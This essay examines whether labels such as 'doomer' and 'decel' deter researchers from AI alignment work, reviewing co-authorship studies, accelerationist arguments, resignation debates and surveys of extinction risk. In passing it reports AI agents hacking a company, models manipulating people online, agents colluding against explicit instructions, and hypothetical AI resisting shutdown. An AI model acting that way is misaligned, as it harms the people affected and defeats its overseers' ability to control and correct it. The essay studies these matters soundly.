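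Researchers who study work and employment have also tried to get their subject included in AI safety. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that falling shared prosperity and damage to education could build up to a catastrophe, so a field concerned with catastrophes should study them.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition would settle many of these disputes. Studies of racial bias in hiring software and of whether chatbots deceive their testers would both count as AI safety. Whether a project qualifies depends on its aim, not on the researcher's p(doom), friends or employer. Stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb is therefore AI safety work and making the chatbot faster is not, whether an e/acc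 supporter or a doomer does it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that most safety researchers would accept the definition but that many do not follow it in practice, often treating work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. They argue that the dispute is about more than a name, because the borders of a field influence what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult.

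One problem with this definition is that anyone can claim a good aim, and a company could describe almost any improvement to its product as a reduction in harm. The definition is also too broad to identify who works on alignment in particular, since it would include a privacy lawyer. Still, it shows that a label such as "doomer" has little to do with whether someone's work makes AI safer.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

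If these borders affect careers, they should also affect who writes papers with whom. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this for AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that matched a keyword but were about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

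Roytburg and Miller classed papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and those with both as mixed. Just 9.5% of the papers were mixed. Roytburg and Miller also scored each author by the keywords in all of that person's papers. They then built a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

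In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with others in ethics. (The overall figure is higher because it counts each collaboration between the fields once, while the separate figures count it once for each field.) If two groups of similar size mixed freely, about half of collaborations would stay within a group.

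The 83.1% figure probably overstates the gap. About half of the authors in the network had used both kinds of keyword, so they had at least some contact with the other field's subject matter. The method also tends to give co-authors the same label automatically. If two people write a paper about reward hacking, its keywords count towards both of their scores and make both look more like safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels or the links at random, but this comparison cannot correct for the problem because shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and the papers they share.

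Their other measurements suggest a milder separation. They counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of five or fewer co-authorship links.

| Pair of authors | Share connected within five steps |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |
| One of each, with labels shuffled at random | 21.5% |

Safety and ethics researchers are further apart than chance would predict. But two ethics researchers are even less likely to be connected than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, so part of the apparent divide between the fields comes from ethics researchers being scattered.

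Roytburg and Miller also warn that the link between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure is still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled. Most of that dependence seems to come from a few very prolific collaborators, as in many sciences, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

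The study leaves out journals and preprints, and it cannot detect people who read each other's work without writing together. More importantly, its data don't show what labels researchers used for each other. Safety researchers often train in machine learning and ethics researchers in law or the social sciences. They attend different conferences and apply to different funders. These differences could explain why the two groups seldom write papers together, as they do for chemists and historians, even if the labels had no effect.

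A better test would compare co-authorship before and after the labels spread in late 2023. Roytburg and Miller's data cover both periods, but their main results combine all the years. Even a widening gap would be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT's release only a year earlier had changed what both fields studied. It would help to compare the two fields with another neighbouring pair that nobody had given hostile names.

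### Mostly they ignore each other

Separate networks could reflect hostility or just indifference. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguish four ways the two camps might treat each other. They had a language model score 3,536 papers on how far each engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two, then sorted the papers by their scores.

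| Mode | What it involves | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Not engaging with the other field's ideas | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | Trying to discredit the other field | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Acknowledging the other field but working separately | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | Facing disagreements while looking for shared problems | 1.2% | 2.1% |

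Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their figure doesn't show that it is deliberate. A paper about noisy data may have no reason to mention ethics, yet it falls into the same category as a paper whose author is avoiding an argument. The smaller categories depend on fine judgements. When the researchers scored 272 papers by hand, their initial agreement was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and revised some scores.

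Open hostility is rare in print and comes more often from ethics researchers. Some of it is boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, with people arguing about who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics. Some critics attribute bad intentions to the founders of AI safety, while others dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers". But academic papers are a poor place to look for name-calling, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not cover social media, where people use words like "doomer" much more freely. They also say that the main causes of confrontation may be funding and differences between the communities, which they did not examine.

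Bo and colleagues came closer to the causes by surveying 93 people in AI safety and ethics and interviewing 17 of them. They recruited most participants through a conference that tries to bring the two fields together. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least often. Yet the disciplines largely agreed on how serious four possible harms were, including human extinction, so their separation did not come from one side thinking the other's fears absurd. People who attend such a conference are probably more tolerant than those who stay away.

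The survey's questions about barriers covered only what stops researchers from doing studies with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and harm to one's career only 0.93. That last score should have been higher if fear for one's reputation were a large obstacle to such studies. But the survey had no questions about labels, and reputation may matter a great deal to some researchers despite the low average. One interviewee, who wanted to be accepted as a theorist, avoided human studies for fear that "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman".

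## The views that the labels matter little or are deserved

Some people doubt that worry about reputation decides many careers in AI. They think a computer scientist with two offers compares the salaries, the shares, the problems each job involves and the models it gives access to, and gives little weight to a stranger's insult on Twitter.

### Pay, problems and events

Labels like "doomer" plausibly have little effect on who works on alignment, given the sums involved. Labs have offered single researchers $100 million, and no university can afford to train a frontier model. Even the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who argues for stigmatising lab employees, thinks that salaries of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year lead them to ignore their own doubts.

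Researchers are also drawn to work because they find it interesting. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern deep learning, gives an example in an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He recalls playing down colleagues' warnings for years and "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind when ChatGPT came out, because he saw that the field was much further along than he had assumed. Name-calling plays no part in his account. But this is one person's recollection, and a professor as famous as Bengio had little to fear from a label.

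Pay cannot explain why some people work on alignment. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since long before language models made money. Hubinger presumably found the arguments convincing. People who joined that early accepted a subject that most academics dismissed as fringe, so they are the least likely to mind being called doomers.

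If labels matter little, entry into alignment research should depend on jobs and events. Applications should jump when a new model startles people or a lab opens a new team, fall when funding runs short, and barely change when a prominent investor mocks doomers. In recent years, applications to one well-known training programme rose about twentyfold while "doomer" was spreading as an insult, which fits this view.

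Growth is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because it can hide the label's effect. In the earlier calculation, 3,000 imaginary people chose between safety and capabilities work, and the label lowered the appeal of safety by 0.5. Suppose that better pay and alarming news raise its appeal by 1 over the same period. The number of entrants rises from 1,500 to 1,669, so the field looks healthy to anyone counting applications. Without the label, there would have been 1,832 entrants. The label still reduces the number of entrants by 163, almost as many as before.

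If applications fell after a burst of hostility while pay and vacancies stayed the same, that would count against the view that labels matter little. For a cleaner test, a recruiter could send students two versions of an advert for the same job at the same salary, only one of which quoted a newspaper calling the employer "doomers". If far fewer students answered that version, it would be hard to argue that the label had little effect. Evidence that labels affect earnings would also count against the view. An investor who refuses to back a supposed doomer changes what that person can earn, but a study that looked only at earnings would attribute the result to pay.

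### The accelerationist case

Other people accept that the labels hurt and think the hurt is deserved. In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Pethokoukis, in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, describes its main theme as optimism that technology and economic growth improve people's lives. Andreessen thinks free markets are the best way to get both. Fortune (2023) reported that he believes markets can lift people out of poverty, while centralised systems have no need to look out for individuals.

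Andreessen therefore argues that slower AI means later cures, because he thinks medicine is still in the "stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He concludes that any deceleration "will cost lives" and calls the deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". If he is right, people who want a slowdown deserve a harsher label than "decel".

Fortune (2023) also published a reply that asked who exactly wanted to slow AI down in medicine and raised the possibility that AI could end lives. A writer at 404 Media expected to be called a "decel" for criticising the manifesto, but still argued that it attacked a strawman.

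A rough calculation suggests that even a small reduction in the chance of AI killing everyone could offset the deaths caused by delaying it. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths. Just over 8 billion people are alive today, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.075 percentage points, for instance from 5% to 4.925%. Even if AI would prevent every death, a cut of 0.75 points would be enough. This calculation leaves out future generations, who strengthen the case for caution, and the other benefits of growth, which weaken it.

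Andreessen's conclusion therefore follows only if he also assumes that the risk is close to zero or that slowing down would do almost nothing to reduce it. Many accelerationists believe one or the other. David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, fears that caution at home would let a rival country win. In January 2026, he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

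In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the start-up Mechanize, attack the case that AI poses a high risk. They complain that the safety community has no standard argument or single text for a critic to answer. Their word "unfalsifiable" recalls Popper's test for science. One reader replied that people who accept only empirical evidence are refusing to engage with an argument. The founders have a point, because a prediction that AI will behave well until it is powerful enough to misbehave is hard to test. But some events are evidence about the risk, and Benton cites hundreds of OpenAI agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face and Anthropic models manipulating people online. If years of heavy use had passed without such incidents, there would be less reason to worry.

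### "Doomer" as the name of a political programme

Some critics use "doomer" for a political campaign. They point out that its backers spend tens of millions of dollars a year to change the law, and that its opponents need a name for it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that AI safety's political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, had become a major force in the American midterms. Their accelerationist rival, Leading the Future, reported no new donations that quarter, but it had started with more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm and others, so both sides have political programmes.

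A harsher accusation is that the warnings are fake. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested somebody had "orchestrated" the resignation. He also said fear of AI was "becoming a panic" in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders were themselves promoting such accusations, but accepts that well-funded groups do try to spread concern about AI.

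A related theory is that AI companies talk about extinction to promote their products or get their competitors banned. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many rationalists read, rejects it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that the leaders of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to the industry are just as worried.

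Someone may reasonably oppose a law and dislike the people campaigning for it. But people also apply "doomer" to technical researchers who have nothing to do with the campaign, some of whom oppose a pause. If accelerationists value reliable AI, as bayeslord said they do, they are worse off whenever the insult discourages a student from alignment work.

### Did events prove the doomers wrong?

In August 2025 Sacks gave a more specific reason for thinking the label deserved. "Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote in a post that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes at length. Lichtenberg's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025) reports that Sacks understood doomers to predict that one AI would suddenly start improving itself and leave every competitor behind. He argued that five American companies instead kept overtaking one another, and that open-source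 models, which anyone can download and adapt, offered 80% to 90% of the capability for 10% to 20% of the cost. He also expected many specialised applications to share the profits. He thought people would stay in charge because models were "still at zero" at setting their own goals and needed someone to prompt them, check the output and repeat the process.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many users after the company's extravagant promises.

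Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* presents the response of the people Sacks and Krishnan were talking about, based on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a book on controlling AI, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, who was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman, said that even if AGI were 30 years away, many people should be working on it now. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, called the White House posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Most of the interviewees expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. So they had given the evidence some weight, which people defending an identity might have refused to do, but they were still just as worried about what would happen when such systems arrived.

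Sacks had a fair argument against one forecast, that of a single runaway AI, and he added that the situation could change. Krishnan's verdict looks premature. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Buterin is not an accelerationist, but he wants open models and distrusts any small group that controls AI. Sacks's point about people staying in charge has also held up poorly, since Bengio reports that agents have colluded with each other against explicit instructions. The competition that pleased Sacks has continued, but Benton thinks it pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would harm it too much.

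### "Doomer" as a description

Some people close to the safety community defend "doomer" as the only short name for a real cluster of beliefs common around MIRI, of which pessimism about AI is just one. "AI pessimist" would be too broad, because it also fits AI ethics researchers who think the technology does great harm but dismiss talk of extinction as nonsense.

One defender of the label "doomer" blames the movement itself for the lack of a better word. The movement used to call itself the AI safety or alignment community, until Yudkowsky decided that those names had come to cover too much else. He promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, but few people adopted it. Critics could then use either a polite name that the movement had rejected or "doomer", which was rude but which everybody understood. The defender promised to switch if the movement agreed on a new name.

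The defence that "doomer" accurately names a cluster of beliefs is a good one among people who already know one another's views. Outside that circle, listeners may not know which beliefs the word covers, and many will think of fatalism or a political faction. An accurate label can also do harm, as "ex-convict" shows. A student may avoid alignment research because "doomer" correctly describes the people who do it.

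### Stigma against people who build frontier AI

Social pressure also comes from the people called doomers. Miller wants them to stigmatise anyone who builds, funds or defends frontier AI, because he thinks technical warnings alone will not work. He argues that people judge other people more readily than abstract risks, and that a parent who says a company may kill everyone's children but stays friendly with its staff does not sound serious. Campaigners cannot match the companies' salaries, but they can make the jobs less prestigious. Miller would lift the stigma from employees who quit and tell the public what they saw.

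Miller's targets include safety researchers at the labs, whose work he regards as public relations. Some people who share his fears would spare those merely associated with the industry. Others would condemn the work but avoid calling anyone evil, because people who are called evil are unlikely to listen. Miller answers that a decade of friendly persuasion achieved nothing. An alignment researcher at OpenAI who read his argument said it only made him less willing to talk to people who argue this way. That is one man's reaction, and campaigners could reply that they care more about students who haven't yet chosen a job.

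Miller's strategy can work only if losing status changes some people's careers. Anyone who expects it to succeed should also expect the label "doomer" to keep some people out of safety work, unless safety researchers care unusually little about status. People who think a salary makes the label irrelevant should likewise not worry much about Miller's strategy.

### Bengio's call to leave

In his open letter of October 2026, Bengio, like Miller in his campaign, wants people to leave the labs, but he calls nobody evil and says he does not "pass judgement" on those who stay. He also accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He argues that safety-minded researchers would do more good elsewhere. Safety teams are failing to slow the race, he says, because their work sometimes conflicts with getting the next model out, and he expects government regulation to come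 too late.

Unlike an insult, Bengio's claim could be shown to be wrong by evidence, for example if safety teams were preventing disasters that nobody else could prevent. His letter does apply moral pressure, since he asks readers whether they want to help push humanity towards the brink. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop AI that is meant to be safe by design, and writes that it lacks "time, and people like you".

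Alexander objects to this kind of advice, which he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out his reasoning before disputing it. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it unlikely. Without one, he thinks humanity's best chance is for companies that care about alignment to stay ahead and use their lead to make powerful AI safe. He argues that if careful people quit and careful companies stop, the lead passes to people who worry less, and that shame would make this worse because it works best on companies whose staff have a conscience. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by Mechanize, agrees with Alexander and adds that monitoring and delays are expensive, so only a company with a lead can sustain them.

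Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He is unsure whether a few more resignations would weaken the careful companies overall, but thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm clearly get attention. Coxon's announcement had 170 million views within days. Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company could stop capabilities research without losing staff by moving them to alignment and products, and could resume if its rivals kept going. Buterin dislikes the plan of staying ahead because every company and country can tell itself that it is the responsible one. Alexander answered that racing was never his first or second choice. His second choice is a pause agreed among the careful companies. Pace (2026) was still disputing that answer on 3 December in *Better Analogies to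 Joining the AI Race*.

How much a resignation affects safety work depends on which job the person leaves and where they go. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his resignation did not reduce Anthropic's safety work. Joe Benton left the company's safety team for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, where he will still work on AI risk. Neither case shows what would happen if most of a lab's alignment researchers left together.

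Alexander believes that most rationalists and effective altruists now support SURA. If so, an alignment researcher at a lab may face disapproval from friends and former colleagues, whose opinion probably matters more to them than Andreessen's. That disapproval could lead more alignment researchers to leave their jobs than the label "doomer" ever has, though many of them would go to other safety organisations.

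### Where the views part

Three disagreements are about facts, and evidence could settle them.

| Disagreement | If labels matter | If labels matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Do worried people stay away? | Some who take the risk seriously avoid alignment research because of what others would call them | They join when there are good jobs, and those who don't join give other reasons |
| Do employers and funders sort by label? | Applicants with the same skills and policy views fare differently if one has a reputation as a doomer | Skills and actual views explain who gets hired and funded |
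| Why do employees keep quiet? | They fear for their reputation | Contracts, company rules or their own judgement stop them |

People who think the labels are deserved can believe either that the labels affect who works on alignment or that they don't. For example, an accelerationist might agree that people lose jobs because they are called "doomers" and welcome that effect.

Benton says many former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified of the systems they build, so worry does not keep everyone out of the labs, though it may affect what they say in public. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reproduces a post in which Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press "to sound sensible". But when Coxon resigned, key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns,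 warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

Contracts can produce the same silence. In a statement posted on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, Anthropic acknowledged that its severance agreements used to include a promise not to disparage the company. It said it was removing such terms and would not enforce old ones against people with safety concerns. If contracts were the main obstacle, criticism should increase once companies drop these terms, even if the name-calling continues. People who fear for their reputation would still stay quiet until enough respected colleagues had spoken.

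## Do researchers outside the field share its fears?

A label can keep people out of alignment research only if they might otherwise have joined. Some people join for the salary or the technical problems, but a computer scientist who thinks the risk is negligible, or who has never encountered the arguments for it, lacks the most obvious motive, so stigma isn't needed to explain why they work on something else. Knowing how many researchers outside the field are worried therefore helps in judging whether the word "doomer" keeps people out.

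Depending on the survey, the answer is anywhere from 3% to about half.

### A 5% chance of extinction

The best-known figure comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The 2,778 respondents had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and made up about 15% of those invited. AI Impacts worded its question about extinction in several ways. In one version, 1,321 people gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very large numbers.

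Journalists and campaigners often prefer a different summary of the same survey. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The range comes from different versions of the question, so wording alone changed the result by more than 13 points.

These answers date from less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, when opinion was already changing quickly. The respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years sooner than AI Impacts had found in 2022. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 round "should be out soon".

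Newer forecasts mostly concern smaller disasters. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Skilled forecasters without that expertise gave 70%. In an earlier report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. Expecting serious harm from AI is therefore common among experts. But many plane crashes kill more than 50 people, and someone could expect an event like that and still find talk of extinction absurd.

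Leaders of AI safety organisations think an AI catastrophe is much more likely than the authors AI Impacts surveyed do. At a meeting in February 2026, the organisers asked such leaders for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let their answers be shared publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. That median is five times the AI authors' figure from 2023, even though only the leaders' question had a deadline. On Bensinger's scale, the typical leader is "AGI-alarmed" and the typical author "AGI-wary". Some of the gap may come from the two years of AI progress between the surveys, and the leaders who withheld their answers may have had different views.

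*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event about AI risk answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Before anyone had spoken, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band and the mean was 50.5%. Most of the difference from the AI Impacts results probably comes from who chose to attend, which is the paper's main explanation. The paper also mentions the passage of time, the use of bands and an extra word, "unimpeded", in the question.

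### The one thing that worries them most

A team at University College London (UCL) got a very different result by asking a question that did not mention extinction. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. The team reports a response rate of about 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Removing unfinished surveys and those without consent left 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Three quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations. They answered in June and July 2024, so the results are also older than the paper's date suggests.

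Respondents answered an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand, sometimes putting an answer into two or three. Only 3% named existential risk, fewer than the 5.1% who named hype. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The 3% figure accurately counts the people who put extinction first, but it leaves out others who might find alignment research worthwhile. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4% of answers. One respondent in it feared people making "high-stakes decisions using AI without knowing that is aligned with our interests", which describes alignment researchers' work well without mentioning extinction. In a third category, 3.8% worried that AI models are black boxes, the problem interpretability researchers are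 trying to solve. If no answer fell into more than one of these three categories, almost 11% of respondents named something alignment researchers study.

### Why the numbers differ

A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% and be certain that criminals already use AI to rob pensioners. Asked for a probability, she would truthfully answer 10% and be among the roughly 40% of respondents counted as worried in the AI Impacts survey. Asked what worries her most, she would just as truthfully write about fraud, and the UCL team would classify her answer as malicious use.

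The opposite can happen too. Someone who has never thought about extinction may enter 5% because the form requires a number and zero seems arrogant. That person would have been very unlikely to raise the subject unprompted, and probably isn't very worried about it.

Researchers can also be worried and enthusiastic about AI at the same time. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also summarise an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. A researcher who sees both might go into safety work or take a capabilities job and try to do it carefully.

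O'Donovan and colleagues consider the AI Impacts survey the weaker of the two. They argue that it treated AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of one particular disaster left respondents no way to raise other concerns. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, so its questions could prompt respondents to think about extinction, and its interests could attract people who already care about the subject.

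Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports related complaints. One researcher who had ignored the survey invitation suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". Another, Thomas Dietterich, doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". That is a serious problem for judging how dangerous AI is, but it matters less for explaining careers, because people choose jobs based on what they believe, even if they formed those beliefs carelessly.

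AI Impacts has defended its methods. It reanalysed the survey in December 2024, made the code public, and published answers to questions about its methodology in October 2025. It had also found that most of the groups of researchers it compared responded at similar rates. But the opinions of those who didn't respond are unknown, so worried researchers may still have been more likely to reply.

The open question is biased too, because it allows only one worry and so favours whatever is in the news. The UCL team also takes a position in the debate. It presents the 3% as "a corrective" to the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks, and wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team says the answers are valuable because they show how researchers currently perceive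 risk, and does not offer them as predictions. Read that way, the answers don't contradict the AI Impacts survey.

Self-selection alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Suppose 40% of AI Impacts respondents were worried, meaning they gave extinction at least a 10% chance. The true share would be 25% if worried researchers were twice as likely to respond as the rest, and 57% if they were half as likely. Under the same two assumptions, the UCL survey's 3% would become 1.5% or 6%. Even if worried researchers were overrepresented in the AI Impacts survey and underrepresented in the UCL survey, the true shares would still be far apart, at 25% and 6%. Unless the bias was much stronger than this, most of the difference must come from what the surveys asked.

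### How well researchers know the arguments

People may have little basis for their opinions about extinction. Field tested this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, of whom 111 (10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The rest were mainly doctoral students, some of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and members of an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and only about ten worked on safety.

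Field asked people how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. The table gives the percentage who had never heard of each idea or had only heard of it.

| Idea | What it means | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | Making AI systems pursue what people intend | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly | 58% | 63% |
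| Instrumental convergence | The prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will seek some of the same things, such as their own survival | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Yudkowsky's idea of having AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer | 77% | 80% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. This contradicts the detailed results, in which 37% knew more than the name. The 21% seems to be the share who knew the idea at least fairly well.

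Researchers can know about a problem without knowing the term for it. An engineer might have worried for years that an AI system would resist being switched off without learning that philosophers call this an example of instrumental convergence. Field also asked about terms from ordinary machine learning, and 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation. This is a standard name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its examples, which many of those respondents presumably do every week.

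Even so, Field found that the people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned, and concluded that safety researchers should start by explaining the basics. That would help if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. But people who think a subject is silly don't read much about it, so the lack of concern could equally cause the unfamiliarity.

The second possibility leaves some room for labels. If a student skips articles about alignment because friends say only doomers read them, the student will show up in a survey as unfamiliar and unworried. Stigma would have kept out someone who never came to fear AI. Field didn't ask respondents why they hadn't read more, so the survey can't identify such people. The style of the writing may also put researchers off. Field cites interviews with around 100 AI experts, begun by Vael Gates in 2022, which suggested that machine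 learning researchers prefer technical material by other machine learning researchers to anything philosophical.

### Approval without alarm

Field's respondents were friendlier to safety work than their unfamiliarity might suggest. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43% thought people generally overstated these risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample thought both that researchers should be concerned about the risks and that people overstated them.

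On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement, academics averaged 3.95 on whether researchers should be concerned, and safety researchers averaged 4.71. The two groups differed much more on whether the risks are overstated, where academics averaged 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. People in industry were slightly more sceptical than the academics, averaging 3.57 on that question.

Many researchers outside the field, then, seem to approve of work on these problems but think the people doing it exaggerate. They could respect alignment papers without ever considering writing one. Some of Field's other results explain the lack of urgency. About 42% of respondents thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement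 of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

Rapid progress in AI may have changed some of these opinions since. Someone who stayed out of alignment research because AGI seemed distant has a reason to reconsider as it gets closer, whatever accelerationists call the people who work on alignment.

### How many researchers are "decels"?

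Field also asked people when the world should build AGI, defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| When to build AGI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| As fast as possible | 23% |
| Soon, but not as fast as possible | 28% |
| Eventually, but not soon | 42% |
| Never | 7% |

About half of the participants wanted to wait or never build the technology, so the e/acc insult "decel" would apply to about half the profession. Those who wanted maximum speed were a minority in industry too, at 36%, although only 18 people from industry took part. Three quarters of the few safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", and hardly any fit the caricature of wanting to halt the technology for good.

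Tech Brew (2025) reported similar opinions from what appears to be the UCL survey. Four in ten respondents said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, so most of those who oppose that pace evidently have some other reason, and calling them doomers would misdescribe them.

More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Wanting a slowdown is a stronger position than opposing maximum speed, so the higher figure could mean that opinion has hardened since 2024. It could also mean that a different sort of researcher answered, or that the question made slowing down sound more attractive.

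An insult works best when it picks out a small and unpopular group. If the result does reflect researchers in general, "doomer" might be a weak insult among them. A researcher who wants AI to slow down may feel isolated among venture capitalists, but a colleague quite possibly agrees. However, people can be wrong about what their colleagues think, especially if everyone keeps quiet for fear of being the odd one out.

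### A pool of worried people

The UCL team found 165,226 researchers with recent AI papers before choosing whom to invite. If 3% of them put existential risk first, that is about 5,000 people. If the AI Impacts range of 37.8% to 51.4% holds for the same group, between 62,000 and 85,000 of them would put at least a 10% chance on something as bad as extinction. These estimates are crude because the two surveys drew on different populations and people who didn't respond may think differently. Some of the worried researchers already work on safety.

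Even the lower figure is large for a field that hardly anyone worked in until recently. If the sceptics are right that most AI researchers are unworried, there are still thousands of people whom a label might deter. The surveys also leave out undergraduates and others who haven't published, who are probably the easiest to deter because they haven't settled on a career.

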